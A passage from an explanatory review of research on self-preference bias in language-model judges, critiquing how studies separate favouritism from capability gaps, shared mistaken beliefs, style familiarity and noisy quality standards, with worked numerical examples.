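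This explanation works better for weak judges than for strong ones. Suppose a judge with 90% accuracy gets 100 questions wrong. If errors are independent, another model with 90% accuracy will fail on 10 of those 100, while one with 40% accuracy will fail on 60. The weaker model therefore supplies six times as many wrong answers that can stand in for the judge's. Shared errors would narrow the gap, but outcome matching doesn't screen out weak models the way it screens out strong ones.

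The correlation is still useful evidence against a gross mismatch, especially because the win rates are similar in size and don't merely rise together. But it has limits:

- Some correlation would appear even with badly chosen stand-ins. The judge and the stand-ins face the same opponents on the same dataset, so both will win often where the opponents are weak.
- The published figures conflict. A correlation of 0.85 would explain about 72% of the variation in win rates, while the accompanying graph gives 79%. Either way, more than a fifth remains unexplained.
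- A win rate describes a model's record over many questions. It can't show that two particular wrong answers are equally convincing.

The researchers also found that the number of stand-ins per question hardly affects the result. A shortage of stand-ins is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the stand-ins could still be poor, because averaging over a larger number of obvious errors doesn't make those errors subtle.

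If judges also favour models from their own family, using those models as stand-ins could hide self-preference. Removing them raised the average difference across the experiments only from 2.0 to 2.3 points. Same-family stand-ins therefore don't account for most of the reduction, although they could matter more for a particular judge.

Roytburg and colleagues suggest that future studies match stand-ins on the model's overall ability as well as on the outcome. Researchers could also have graders outside the experiment rate how convincing each wrong answer is. Comparing answers with similar ratings would address the objection more directly.

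### Is the judge equally uncertain about both?

Roytburg and colleagues also examined how confident the judges were. They used Shannon entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. For a choice between two responses, where the judge gives one of them probability p, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5 and the judge has no preference. It is about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 and zero when the judge is certain.

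For each judge and dataset, the researchers took the questions on which the judge's response was worse. They compared the judge's average entropy when evaluating its own response with its average entropy when evaluating stand-ins from other models. The two averages correlated at 0.85, so judges that were uncertain about their own worse responses tended to be uncertain about other models' too. The researchers take this as a sign that favouritism doesn't drive the uncertainty.

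However, entropy doesn't depend on which response the judge prefers. A judge that gives its own wrong answers a probability of 0.9 and the stand-ins 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits in both cases, even though it strongly favours itself. Because entropy can be equal whether the judge favours itself strongly or not at all, measuring favouritism requires subtracting the probabilities.

Position bias can also look like uncertainty. Suppose a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second. The judge is confident both times, but the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If the researchers averaged the two orders before calculating entropy, as their formulas suggest, some of the uncertainty they found in small judges may be position bias.

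They also compared questions the judge deserved to lose with questions it deserved to win. They reported a positive entropy gap in 33 of the 49 combinations of judge and dataset, which presumably means that judges were less sure on the questions they had failed. This fits their account of why judges err, but the correlation between the size of the gap and the raw harmful rate was only 0.25, so the gap explains about 6% of the variation between judges.

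### When the wrong answers come from different questions

Other researchers have compared how a judge treats its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers without limiting the comparison to questions the judge got wrong. They tend to find more self-preference.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 judges decide whether responses met specific requirements that a program could check. They measured how often each judge wrongly marked a failed requirement as met. They divided this error rate on the judge's own responses by its average error rate on responses by models from other families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

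On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20 and GPT-oss-120B's about 6. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, all but one judge had a ratio above 1, though only two were significantly above it. GPT-5's was 1.47, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so the data don't show whether it was more or less lenient toward its own wrong answers than toward other models'.

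A ratio of 20 doesn't necessarily mean strong favouritism. GPT-5 judged 97% of the LiveCodeBench requirements correctly, so it was probably very good at spotting failures on problems it could solve. Suppose a strong judge accepts 40% of failed code on problems it can't solve and 1% on problems it can, whoever wrote the code. Suppose also that all its own failures are on problems it can't solve, but only 5% of other models' failures are. It will accept 40% of its own failures and 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95% of the others', which gives a ratio of almost 14 without any favouritism.

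Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality. But the ratios don't pair failures on the same problem, so their size is hard to interpret.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model was given wrong answers from all six, including its own, and judged whether each answer was correct. It saw the answers one at a time, in a fresh conversation with no indication of who wrote them. The models readily accepted wrong answers, and on average a model accepted 71% of its own.

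The researchers then fitted a statistical model that allows for two other explanations: some judges accept more answers in general, and some models' mistakes are easier to accept. After these adjustments, all six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepts 60% of comparable wrong answers from other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 78% of its own, and an odds ratio of 8.53 means it accepts about 93%.

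This seems to contrast sharply with Roytburg and colleagues, who found no significant preference in about half of their results. Differences in tasks and formats could explain part of the contrast. But the judges in *Verification Mirage* also evaluated other models' mistakes on questions they had answered correctly themselves, where mistakes should be easier to catch, whereas their own mistakes came only from questions they had failed. Adjusting for each judge's general leniency doesn't remove that difference, so some of the measured preference may come from the confound that Roytburg and colleagues set out to eliminate.

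On the other hand, Jin and colleagues adjust for how acceptable each model's mistakes are, which the outcome-matched baseline doesn't do. Researchers could combine the two methods by keeping only the questions that the judge failed, having several judges evaluate every wrong answer to them, and then estimating how much more each judge accepts its own. Mistakes that every judge accepts and a judge's general weakness on hard questions would then no longer count as favouritism.

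## Is the judge favouring its authorship or its belief?

A judge that wrongly believes the answer to an exam question is C will tend to favour any response that says C. It votes for its own response, which says C, but it would have voted the same way if another model had written that response. The Evaluator Quality Baseline doesn't rule out this explanation, because it can replace the judge's response with any wrong answer, including A or D.

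How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues analysed more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time (cited in Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*).

Suppose a judge ignores authorship, giving 65% to any response with its own wrong answer and 25% to any response with a different wrong answer. If 60% of the stand-ins share its answer, they average 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 25% = 49%. Subtracting this baseline from the 65% for the judge's own responses leaves an apparent self-preference of 16 points, close to the 19.3 points left for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU.

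### The same-answer control

To separate belief from authorship, researchers could sort the stand-ins by their final answer. On each question that the judge got wrong and the opponent got right, the judge would compare three wrong responses with the opponent's correct one: its own, another model's with the same wrong answer, and another model's with a different wrong answer. Its extra support for its own response then splits into two parts:

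own − different answer = (own − same answer) + (same answer − different answer)

The first bracket is the effect of authorship, and the second is the effect of belief. The table shows four invented results. Each is the judge's average support for a wrong response.

| Own response | Another model's, same wrong answer | Another model's, different wrong answer | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
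| 60% | 60% | 30% | The judge favours its belief, whoever expresses it |
| 60% | 30% | 30% | The judge favours its own response, and the shared answer earns other models nothing |
| 60% | 45% | 30% | Belief and authorship contribute 15 points each |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The judge is bad at rejecting wrong answers in general |

"Authorship" here includes everything that differs between two responses with the same answer. For example, the judge may have argued for C more convincingly than the other model did. To control for this, researchers could have judges that wrote neither response compare the two, then subtract those judges' preference from the first bracket.

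A judge may also no longer believe the answer it gave. Jin and colleagues had their medical models solve questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it. The other 21.0% would make a useful test, since a judge that changes its answer but still favours its old response can't be doing so because it believes the old answer.

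The control needs a lot of questions. Suppose a judge deserves to lose 80 questions and another model also fails on half of them. If the two models give the same answer on 60% of those 40, that leaves 24 stand-ins with the same answer as the judge and 16 with a different one. Code and summaries need a looser definition of "same answer", such as failing the same tests or leaving out the same facts.

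No one appears to have published this exact experiment, but a version of it exists for correct answers. When a question has only one right answer, two correct responses must both give it, so the judge's belief supports them equally. Roytburg and colleagues compared better responses and found practically no difference between judges' own and the stand-ins. On mathematics and exam questions, this comparison amounts to a same-answer control. The result shows no sign of an authorship effect, but the average also includes tasks with no single right answer.

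Jin and colleagues found something different on a smaller set of 1,200 medical answers, half of them correct. After adjustments, the six judges accepted their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers about 10 points more often than other models' correct ones. Both gaps could come from the judges' beliefs about the answers rather than from favouritism towards their own work. The gap on correct answers could arise because a judge's own correct answers come only from questions it got right, while other models' correct answers include some to questions it got wrong, where it believes a different answer. Jin and colleagues don't settle why the judges prefer their own wrong answers, but mention shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes.

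### Does agreeing with oneself count as illegitimate?

By the definition used so far, this vote is illegitimate self-preference, because the judge chose its own response and that response was worse. The vote adds the same error to a leaderboard or a set of training data whatever caused it.

When a judge votes for its own wrong answer because it believes the answer is right, calling the vote favouritism would be misleading. A teacher who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia marks her own answer as correct, but she also gives full marks to every student who wrote "Sydney". She judges that question badly and wrongs the students who wrote "Canberra", but she hasn't favoured herself over the students who share her belief.

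The right remedy depends on whether the judge is favouring its authorship or its belief. Hiding who wrote each response doesn't correct a mistaken belief, and neither does replacing the judge with another model that makes the same mistake. An answer key would correct the belief, but the judge could still prefer familiar wording when both responses are right.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, argue that eliminating self-preference completely would require a judge to decide without regard to what it believes is correct, which no one would want. They suggest trying instead to stop judges from relying too heavily on their prior belief. On this view, a judge is at fault if it reads a sound argument for answer B and still votes for C because it started with C, but less clearly so if the argument for B was an unsupported lucky guess.

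It therefore seems best to count belief-driven votes as errors when scoring a judge, but not as evidence that the judge favours its own authorship.

### Teaching a judge to recognise its own text

To favour a text because it wrote it, a judge must be able to tell that the text is its own. Panickssery and colleagues tested whether this ability, called self-recognition, is associated with self-preference. Without extra training, GPT-4 distinguished its own news summaries from those written by people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further, or fine-tuned them, to identify their own summary in a pair. With 500 training examples, both models exceeded 90% accuracy.

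The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. It also held when the researchers trained a model on one news dataset and tested it on the other.

The researchers checked two other explanations. One was that models might recognise their summaries because those summaries were better, but judges didn't generally prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries to the original models', giving them an average of 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference. The other was that fine-tuning of any kind might have changed the models' preferences. To test this, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and these copies fell on the same line.

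This makes a fluke less likely but doesn't establish the cause, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. In both tests, the model picks one of two summaries. A model trained to pick its own summary might keep picking it when asked which is better, even if ordinary self-preference works differently. In the control models, recognition and preference rise and fall together, which would also happen if some third property caused both.

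That third property could be belief. Writing a summary means deciding which facts matter, and a judge could both recognise and prefer a summary that reflects its own priorities. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* also cites later work on ten models that found no consistent self-recognition, so the ability may not be general.

### Changing the wording

Mahbub and Feng changed the cues to authorship rather than the judges. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words, giving an option and a short reason. The researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. When the judge had answered wrongly and its opponent correctly, the correlation between recognising an answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63.

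They then had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The chosen option stayed the same, so the judge's belief should have supported the answer as much as before. The table gives results for four of the nine judges, in percent.

| Judge | Recognised its own answers | Chose the opponent's correct answer, original wording | Chose it after two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
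| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.0 | 28.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.2 | 28.3 | 31.4 |

All four judges became a little more willing to reject their own wrong answers when the answers were reworded, so wording matters to some extent. It is unlikely that this happened because rewording made the answers worse. Thirty annotators found no difference in quality across 2,500 comparisons of original and reworded answers, and judges reacted less to rewording when the answer came from another model.

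The results fit less well with the idea that wording affects preference through recognition. Mistral-Small hardly ever recognised its own answers, yet its preferences changed the most. The researchers saw a similar mismatch when they restyled wrong code without changing what it did. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B chose the opponent's correct code 22.7% of the time before restyling and 54.5% after, although its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. Against GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B recognised its restyled code less often (17.1% instead of 25.6%) but was no more likely to reject it. Each of these figures is probably based on a few dozen programs at most, so they are only suggestive.

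Mahbub and Feng also tried a stronger change, in which each judge paraphrased the opponent's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. If style were the only cause, self-preference should have disappeared, but judges recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong ones more. The researchers conclude that once the styles matched, judges chose the answer they agreed with.

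That reading is reasonable, but a judge that thinks an answer is wrong might also paraphrase it badly, and the annotators checked only the synonym replacements. In another experiment, cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half.

The experiment closest to the same-answer control set style and belief against each other. The judge wrote a reason for the opponent's correct option, and the opponent wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The judge then chose between the option it had rejected, explained in its own words, and the option it had chosen, explained in the opponent's words. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when they had written the reason for it, while the two weaker judges became less likely to.

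Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that strong models put their own writing ahead of their original choice. But a strong model asked to defend the correct option will often argue well for it, while its opponent has to defend a wrong option, so the judge may have been persuaded by the better argument. Keeping the wrong option fixed and changing only who explained it would avoid this problem.

### Changing the label

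Relabelling a response can change its apparent author without changing its text. Panickssery and colleagues told judges which summary was their own, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the labels reversed. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs. Reversing the labels made no clear difference for them on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either.

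In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae and colleagues had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and repeat this 30 times. The same models then scored the resulting sets from 1 to 7. Because the sentences were prewritten, the sets did not reflect the models' writing styles. But the models' preferences differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

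Without labels, judges rated their own selections only 0.003 points higher on average after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness (95% interval −0.05 to +0.06). This excludes Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which mostly gave one of two adjacent scores. With all ten judges included, the difference was 0.18 points. Taste is the nearest thing to belief in this task, so the result suggests that a judge doesn't automatically reward choices it would have made itself. However, the judges varied considerably, so opposite preferences could be cancelling out in the average.

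The researchers then paired each judge's selections with others that it had scored about equally, and labelled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Calling a selection the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with the other label. The true source changed the score by only 0.02 points, which was not significant.

The 0.02 is not independent evidence that true authorship doesn't affect judges' scores. Chae and colleagues matched the pairs on each judge's own unlabelled scores, so if a judge had overrated its own selections, matching would have paired them with better ones and hidden the bias. The unlabelled experiment is the better test of the effect of true authorship, while the labelled one shows the effect of telling a judge who the author is.

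Most judges scored selections higher under the "own" label and lower under the "other" label than with no label. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores under the "other" label but didn't raise them under the "own" label. In a repeat of the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, report that telling judges who wrote a piece of insecure code had little effect on how risky they rated it. A given model's average ratings under different stated authors typically stayed within half a point of one another on a scale of 0 to 10. A shift of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale is also small, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Neither experiment shows whether a judge reacts the same way when it has to infer authorship. *The Judge Is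 Not Impartial* reports that explicit knowledge of model identity did not explain why judges ranked their own medical answers higher, so labels are unlikely to account for self-preference in general.

### Authors and fresh copies

A fresh copy is the same model in a new conversation, with no record of having written the response. It has the same ability as the author, the same general beliefs and the same familiarity with the model's style. Comparing the two therefore removes the capability gap and isolates the effect of having written the response earlier in the same conversation.

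*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* comes close to this design. Guey and Bougault had models write drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write everything in capitals. A program confirmed that the draft failed and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a fresh model chose whether to accept the same edit in a new one.

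Over 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and fresh models rejected 20.4%. This is the same non-significant difference of −5.1 points as before, with no sign that authors defended their drafts. But the fresh models came from other families, so the experiment didn't control for differences in capability. Rejection rates were similar for all four authors, from 13.7% to 17.5%, but ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% for the fresh models. The difference therefore depends heavily on how strict the comparison models were. An earlier pilot used the same model on both sides. The model accepted 44.3% of the edits when told that the draft was its own and 43.5% when told that it was another model's, but the test covered only 35 edits to 11 drafts.

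Of the 39 reasons authors gave for rejecting a good edit, 38 were supposed flaws in the edit and one was a preference for the original. This fits mistaken belief better than attachment to the draft, although a model's stated reason may not be what determined its decision.

Khullar and colleagues had a model write a fix for a software bug, then had it rate how likely the fix was to be correct, either in the same conversation or as a fresh copy in a new conversation where the user supplied the code. They used tests to determine which fixes worked and measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated a fix from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single turn. The scores dropped mainly because GPT-5 gave faulty code higher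 ratings.

The model and the code were the same each time, so neither a capability gap nor a difference in style can explain the drop. The conversation format alone is also unlikely to explain it, because Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's fixes in both formats.

Tsui (2025) found a related effect in *Self-Correction Bench* by inserting the same error into either the user's message or the model's own earlier output. Across 14 open models, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, meaning errors that a model corrected in the user's text but missed in its own. Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which would be unlikely if the models firmly believed the errors.

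Other comparisons found little difference between authors and fresh copies. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models showed a similar pattern of approval when they judged an answer immediately after writing it and when they acted as outside judges. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6, then asked the same model to find them. Its F1, a score that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that was not significant. Song excluded one run because he couldn't verify its records, and the remaining records for these conditions don't include the model's raw output.

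In most of the judge experiments discussed earlier, the judge sees the responses in a new conversation. The self-preference in those experiments therefore has to come from something a fresh copy of the model shares with the author, such as its beliefs or its response to familiar wording, and not from having just written the text.

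## Controlling for quality when no answer can be checked

A summary, a translation or a piece of advice has no answer key. To find out whether a judge overrates its own responses, researchers need another standard of quality, and errors in that standard can look like bias in the judge. Some researchers use human votes or other models' verdicts as the standard. Others compare several judges' verdicts on the same responses, which holds quality constant.

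### Human votes

Many human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two models and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, so a model's reputation can't influence the visitor's choice.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri used 33,000 of these conversations to test eight judges, all early models such as GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. They took the pairs that included the judge's own response and calculated:

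bias = how often the judge agrees with people who preferred its response − how often it agrees with people who preferred the opponent's

People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (94.5%). They preferred the opponent's in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (42.5%). Its bias is therefore 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52. A judge that always agreed with people would score 0, and so would one that flipped a coin. A judge that always chose its own response would score 1.

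GPT-4 had the highest score, followed by Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B. The other five judges scored fairly close to zero, and three of them had slightly negative scores.

In one example, a user asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then gave a similar list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 both preferred GPT-3.5's direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Neither answer contains a clear error, so the disagreement is about style.

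The weak point of this method is that people make mistakes too. Suppose a strong model's response is truly better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the worse response 10% of the time. Two such voters would agree with each other 82% of the time, about as often as the annotators of Zheng and colleagues did. The votes then look like this:

| | Voter prefers the model's response | Voter prefers the opponent's response |
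|---|---|---|
| Model's response truly better | 810 | 90 |
| Opponent's response truly better | 10 | 90 |

A perfect judge would agree with 810 of the 820 votes for the model (99%) but with only 90 of the 180 votes for the opponent (50%). Its bias score would be 0.49, almost as high as GPT-4's. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of its pairs, so a large part of GPT-4's score could have come from voters' errors. If a model is usually worse than its opponents, the same errors would make it look biased against itself even if it judged perfectly.

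This problem also matters for the LMArena experiment that Chen and colleagues added to their paper in its December 2025 revision. They say the experiment extends their findings to a more subjective setting. One of those findings is that stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own response when it is worse. If human votes replace the answer key, voters' errors alone could produce that pattern. In the example above, a perfect judge would choose its own response in 50% of the pairs where the voter preferred the opponent's. If the judge's responses were truly better in only 100 of the 1,000 pairs, the figure would be about 1%.

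### Familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favour text they find familiar, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is based on the probability that a model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one half, the text's perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A model's own responses usually have low perplexity for it because it wrote them by choosing likely tokens.

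The researchers grouped pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and compared each judge's votes in each group with people's. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. Among pairs with similar differences, these four voted much the same way whether or not one of the responses was their own. This suggests that they were responding to familiarity and not to authorship itself.

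However, the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge that showed the most self-preference. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured familiar text more than people did, but the Chatbot Arena data contained no human votes on those models' own responses. The evidence is also correlational. A judge may find a text hard to predict because it doesn't understand the subject, and it may mark the text down for the same reason.

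### A panel of gold judges

Collecting human votes for every new model is expensive, so *Beyond the Surface* uses a panel of three other models, the "gold judges", and takes their majority verdict as the measure of quality. The judge being tested and the panel compare the same responses, and the score is the difference between the two win rates:

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own responses − panel's win rate for those responses

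DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. It corresponds to the bias that Roytburg and colleagues define as SP − Acc, but it uses the panel's verdicts instead of an answer key.

Subtracting the panel's win rate can reverse a conclusion. On general instructions from AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own responses a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, while Llama gave Qwen's responses 50.0%. Comparing only these two judges suggests that one of them favours itself. But the panel gave Qwen's responses 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points, and by this measure it slightly underrated itself.

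Large models generally scored near zero, and small ones scored much higher. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1 points and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7. The researchers suggest that larger models judge more fairly and accurately.

The two explanations, fairness and accuracy, need to be separated because a judge that can't tell good responses from bad ones will also get a high score if its own responses are poor. Suppose the panel gives a tiny model's responses a win rate of 8%. If the model judges at random, it gives them 50%, so its DBG score is 42 points. This probably happened with Qwen2.5-0.5B, because in the rerun by Roytburg and colleagues, it gave worse responses a win rate of about 50%, whichever model wrote them.

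The same explanation could apply to Llama-3.1-8B, which scored as high as 25.6 points before it was trained to follow instructions and 0.2 afterwards. That training may have reduced favouritism, or it may just have taught the model to judge.

**The capability gap still matters.** The theory behind the DBG score treats a judge's preference as the sum of a real quality gap and a bias:

probability of choosing its own response = σ(quality gap + bias), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

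A bias of 0.5 raises the probability that a judge picks its own response from 50% to 62% when the two responses are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when the quality gap is 3. The panel gave the responses of QwQ-32B, a model trained for long reasoning, a win rate of 92.4%, so even a judge that always chose itself could score no more than 7.6 points. QwQ-32B scored 0.6. Opponents of comparable ability are useful here too, because the same bias changes the score more against them.

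The panel also needs checking. The researchers compared its verdicts with human annotations on 100 pairs of responses from two Llama models. The panel preferred the larger model's response in 66% of pairs, and the annotators did in 63%. The panel and the annotators agreed on only 74% of pairs, but their disagreements went both ways and largely cancelled out.

This is reassuring for large biases but much less so for small ones. With 26 disagreements in 100 pairs, the 3-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Many of the larger models' DBG scores are well within that margin.

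Changing the panel can also change the result. In one experiment, the researchers removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel because they had used it to rewrite responses. Even before any rewriting, Llama-3.1-70B's score was 3.3 points instead of the 0.4 reported earlier, and Llama-3.1-8B's was 18.7 instead of 21.6. Both scores moved by 2.9 points in opposite directions, as we would expect if the two judges' verdicts stayed the same and only the panel's win rate changed.

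### When the panel shares the judge's taste

We can rewrite the DBG score to show what an error in the panel does to it:

DBG score = (judge's win rate − true win rate) − (panel's win rate − true win rate)

The first bracket is the bias we want to measure, and the second is the panel's own error. Suppose models A and B each summarise the same 100 articles, A in bullet points and B in paragraphs. Careful readers with unlimited time would prefer A's summary for 50 articles and B's for the other 50. The table shows the DBG scores A would get as a biased judge that chose its own summary 60 times and as a fair judge that chose it 50 times.

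| Panel | Panel's votes for A's summaries | DBG score if A is biased | DBG score if A is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50 | +10 | 0 |
| Also likes bullet points | 58 | +2 | −8 |
| Dislikes bullet points | 42 | +18 | +8 |

If the panel shares A's preference for bullet points, the measured bias will be much smaller than the real bias, and a fair judge will seem to underrate its own answers. The opposite preference inflates the measured bias and makes a fair judge seem to favour itself.

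Adding more models to the panel reduces random errors in its verdicts but doesn't remove a taste that all the models share. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, so a shared taste is a realistic concern. *Beyond the Surface* uses gold judges from different families than the tested models, which helps, but models from different developers can still have similar tastes.

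Random errors also pull A's win rate with the panel towards 50%. If A's summaries were better for 80 of the 100 articles and the panel chose the wrong summary 10% of the time, it would vote for A about 74 times. A perfect judge would then appear to favour itself by 6 points.

### Adjusting scores by regression

When judges score each response instead of choosing between two, subtracting a third party's score from the judge's can be misleading, because the judge may be stricter than the third party or use a narrower range of scores. Regression can allow for both differences. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues estimate self-bias this way, using third-party scores to control for quality. They also report that judges favour models from their own family.

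The simplest regression of this kind is:

judge's score = a + b × third-party score + c × own

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 if it didn't. The number a allows for the judge's strictness, and b for the range of scores it uses. The self-bias, c, is how much higher the judge scores its own response than another response with the same third-party score. For the earlier judge that gives every summary 3 out of 5, b and c are both zero.

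Regression depends on precise third-party scores. Suppose a fair judge's own responses are one point better on average than other models', and half of the variation in the third party's scores among responses from the same source is random noise. This noise lowers the regression's estimate of b from 1 to 0.5. The regression then removes only half of the one-point difference, and the other half appears as a self-bias of 0.5. A strong model would look biased towards itself and a weak one against itself, as with noisy human votes.

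If the third party shares the judge's preferences, the problem from the panel example recurs, because regression can only adjust for quality as the third party rates it.

### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues had 20 judges compare their own responses with equally good ones from other models. They proceeded as follows:

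1. Each model answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval.
2. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged the scores.
3. They treated two responses to the same question as equally good if their averages differed by no more than 0.25 points.
4. They tested whether each judge could pick the better response when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Judges that succeeded less than 80% of the time counted as incompetent.
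5. They measured how often each judge chose its own response over an equally good one in both orders.
6. They subtracted a baseline, which is how often the judge chose a designated response in both orders when two other models had written the pair.

Scoring by the outside models cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. The table gives results for five judges, in percent or percentage points.

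| Judge | Chose its own in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference | Picked the clearly better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | +22.6 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5 | 37.1 | +2.4 | 82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 | 84 |

Only three of the 20 judges showed no significant preference in either direction. Among the 13 that passed the competence test, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were close to neutral. The researchers found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's responses and its self-preference.

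Without the competence test, Llama-3.2-3B would look perfectly neutral. It almost never gave the same verdict in both answer orders, so it had hardly any opportunity to favour any model.

Subtracting the baseline corrects only for a judge's inconsistency. Yang and colleagues say it also removes general tastes, such as a preference for long responses, but their formula doesn't do this. The baseline counts each pair of other models' responses twice, designating a different response each time. If the judge is consistent, it chooses the designated response in one of the two cases, whatever its tastes. The baseline is therefore half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts.

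Suppose a judge always prefers bullet points. All its own responses use them, and so do half of the other models' responses. It chooses its own response every time the other has no bullet points and half the time when both have them, so it chooses its own 75% of the time overall. The baseline is 50%, so the judge appears to have a self-preference of 25 points, although it would treat any other model's bullet points the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative result could likewise mean that it prefers a style it doesn't usually write in.

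The scores are also too imprecise to support the definition of equal quality. The two outside models' scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25 points the definition permits. More encouragingly, when three experts grouped 1,000 responses by quality, their groups matched the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

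The results for individual kinds of task are less reliable. One table gives Qwen3-235B-Thinking a self-preference of 0.86 on text generation, and another gives 0.336. Even the lower figure is incompatible with its overall score of 0.124, because the second table gives the judge at least 0.336 on three kinds of task that make up 86% of the questions.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce self-preference by having judges choose the better response separately on each of the five qualities, then taking the majority choice as the verdict. A judge that favors its own response for its layout would then also have to rate it higher on other qualities, such as accuracy or logic, for it to win. Across four judges with high self-preference, average self-preference fell by 31.5%, and the judges remained about as good at picking clearly better responses. Asking them to explain their reasoning before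 the verdict was less effective and sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The other three models must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5%. The method also takes more compute, because the judge makes five decisions per comparison instead of one.

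### Several judges on the same responses

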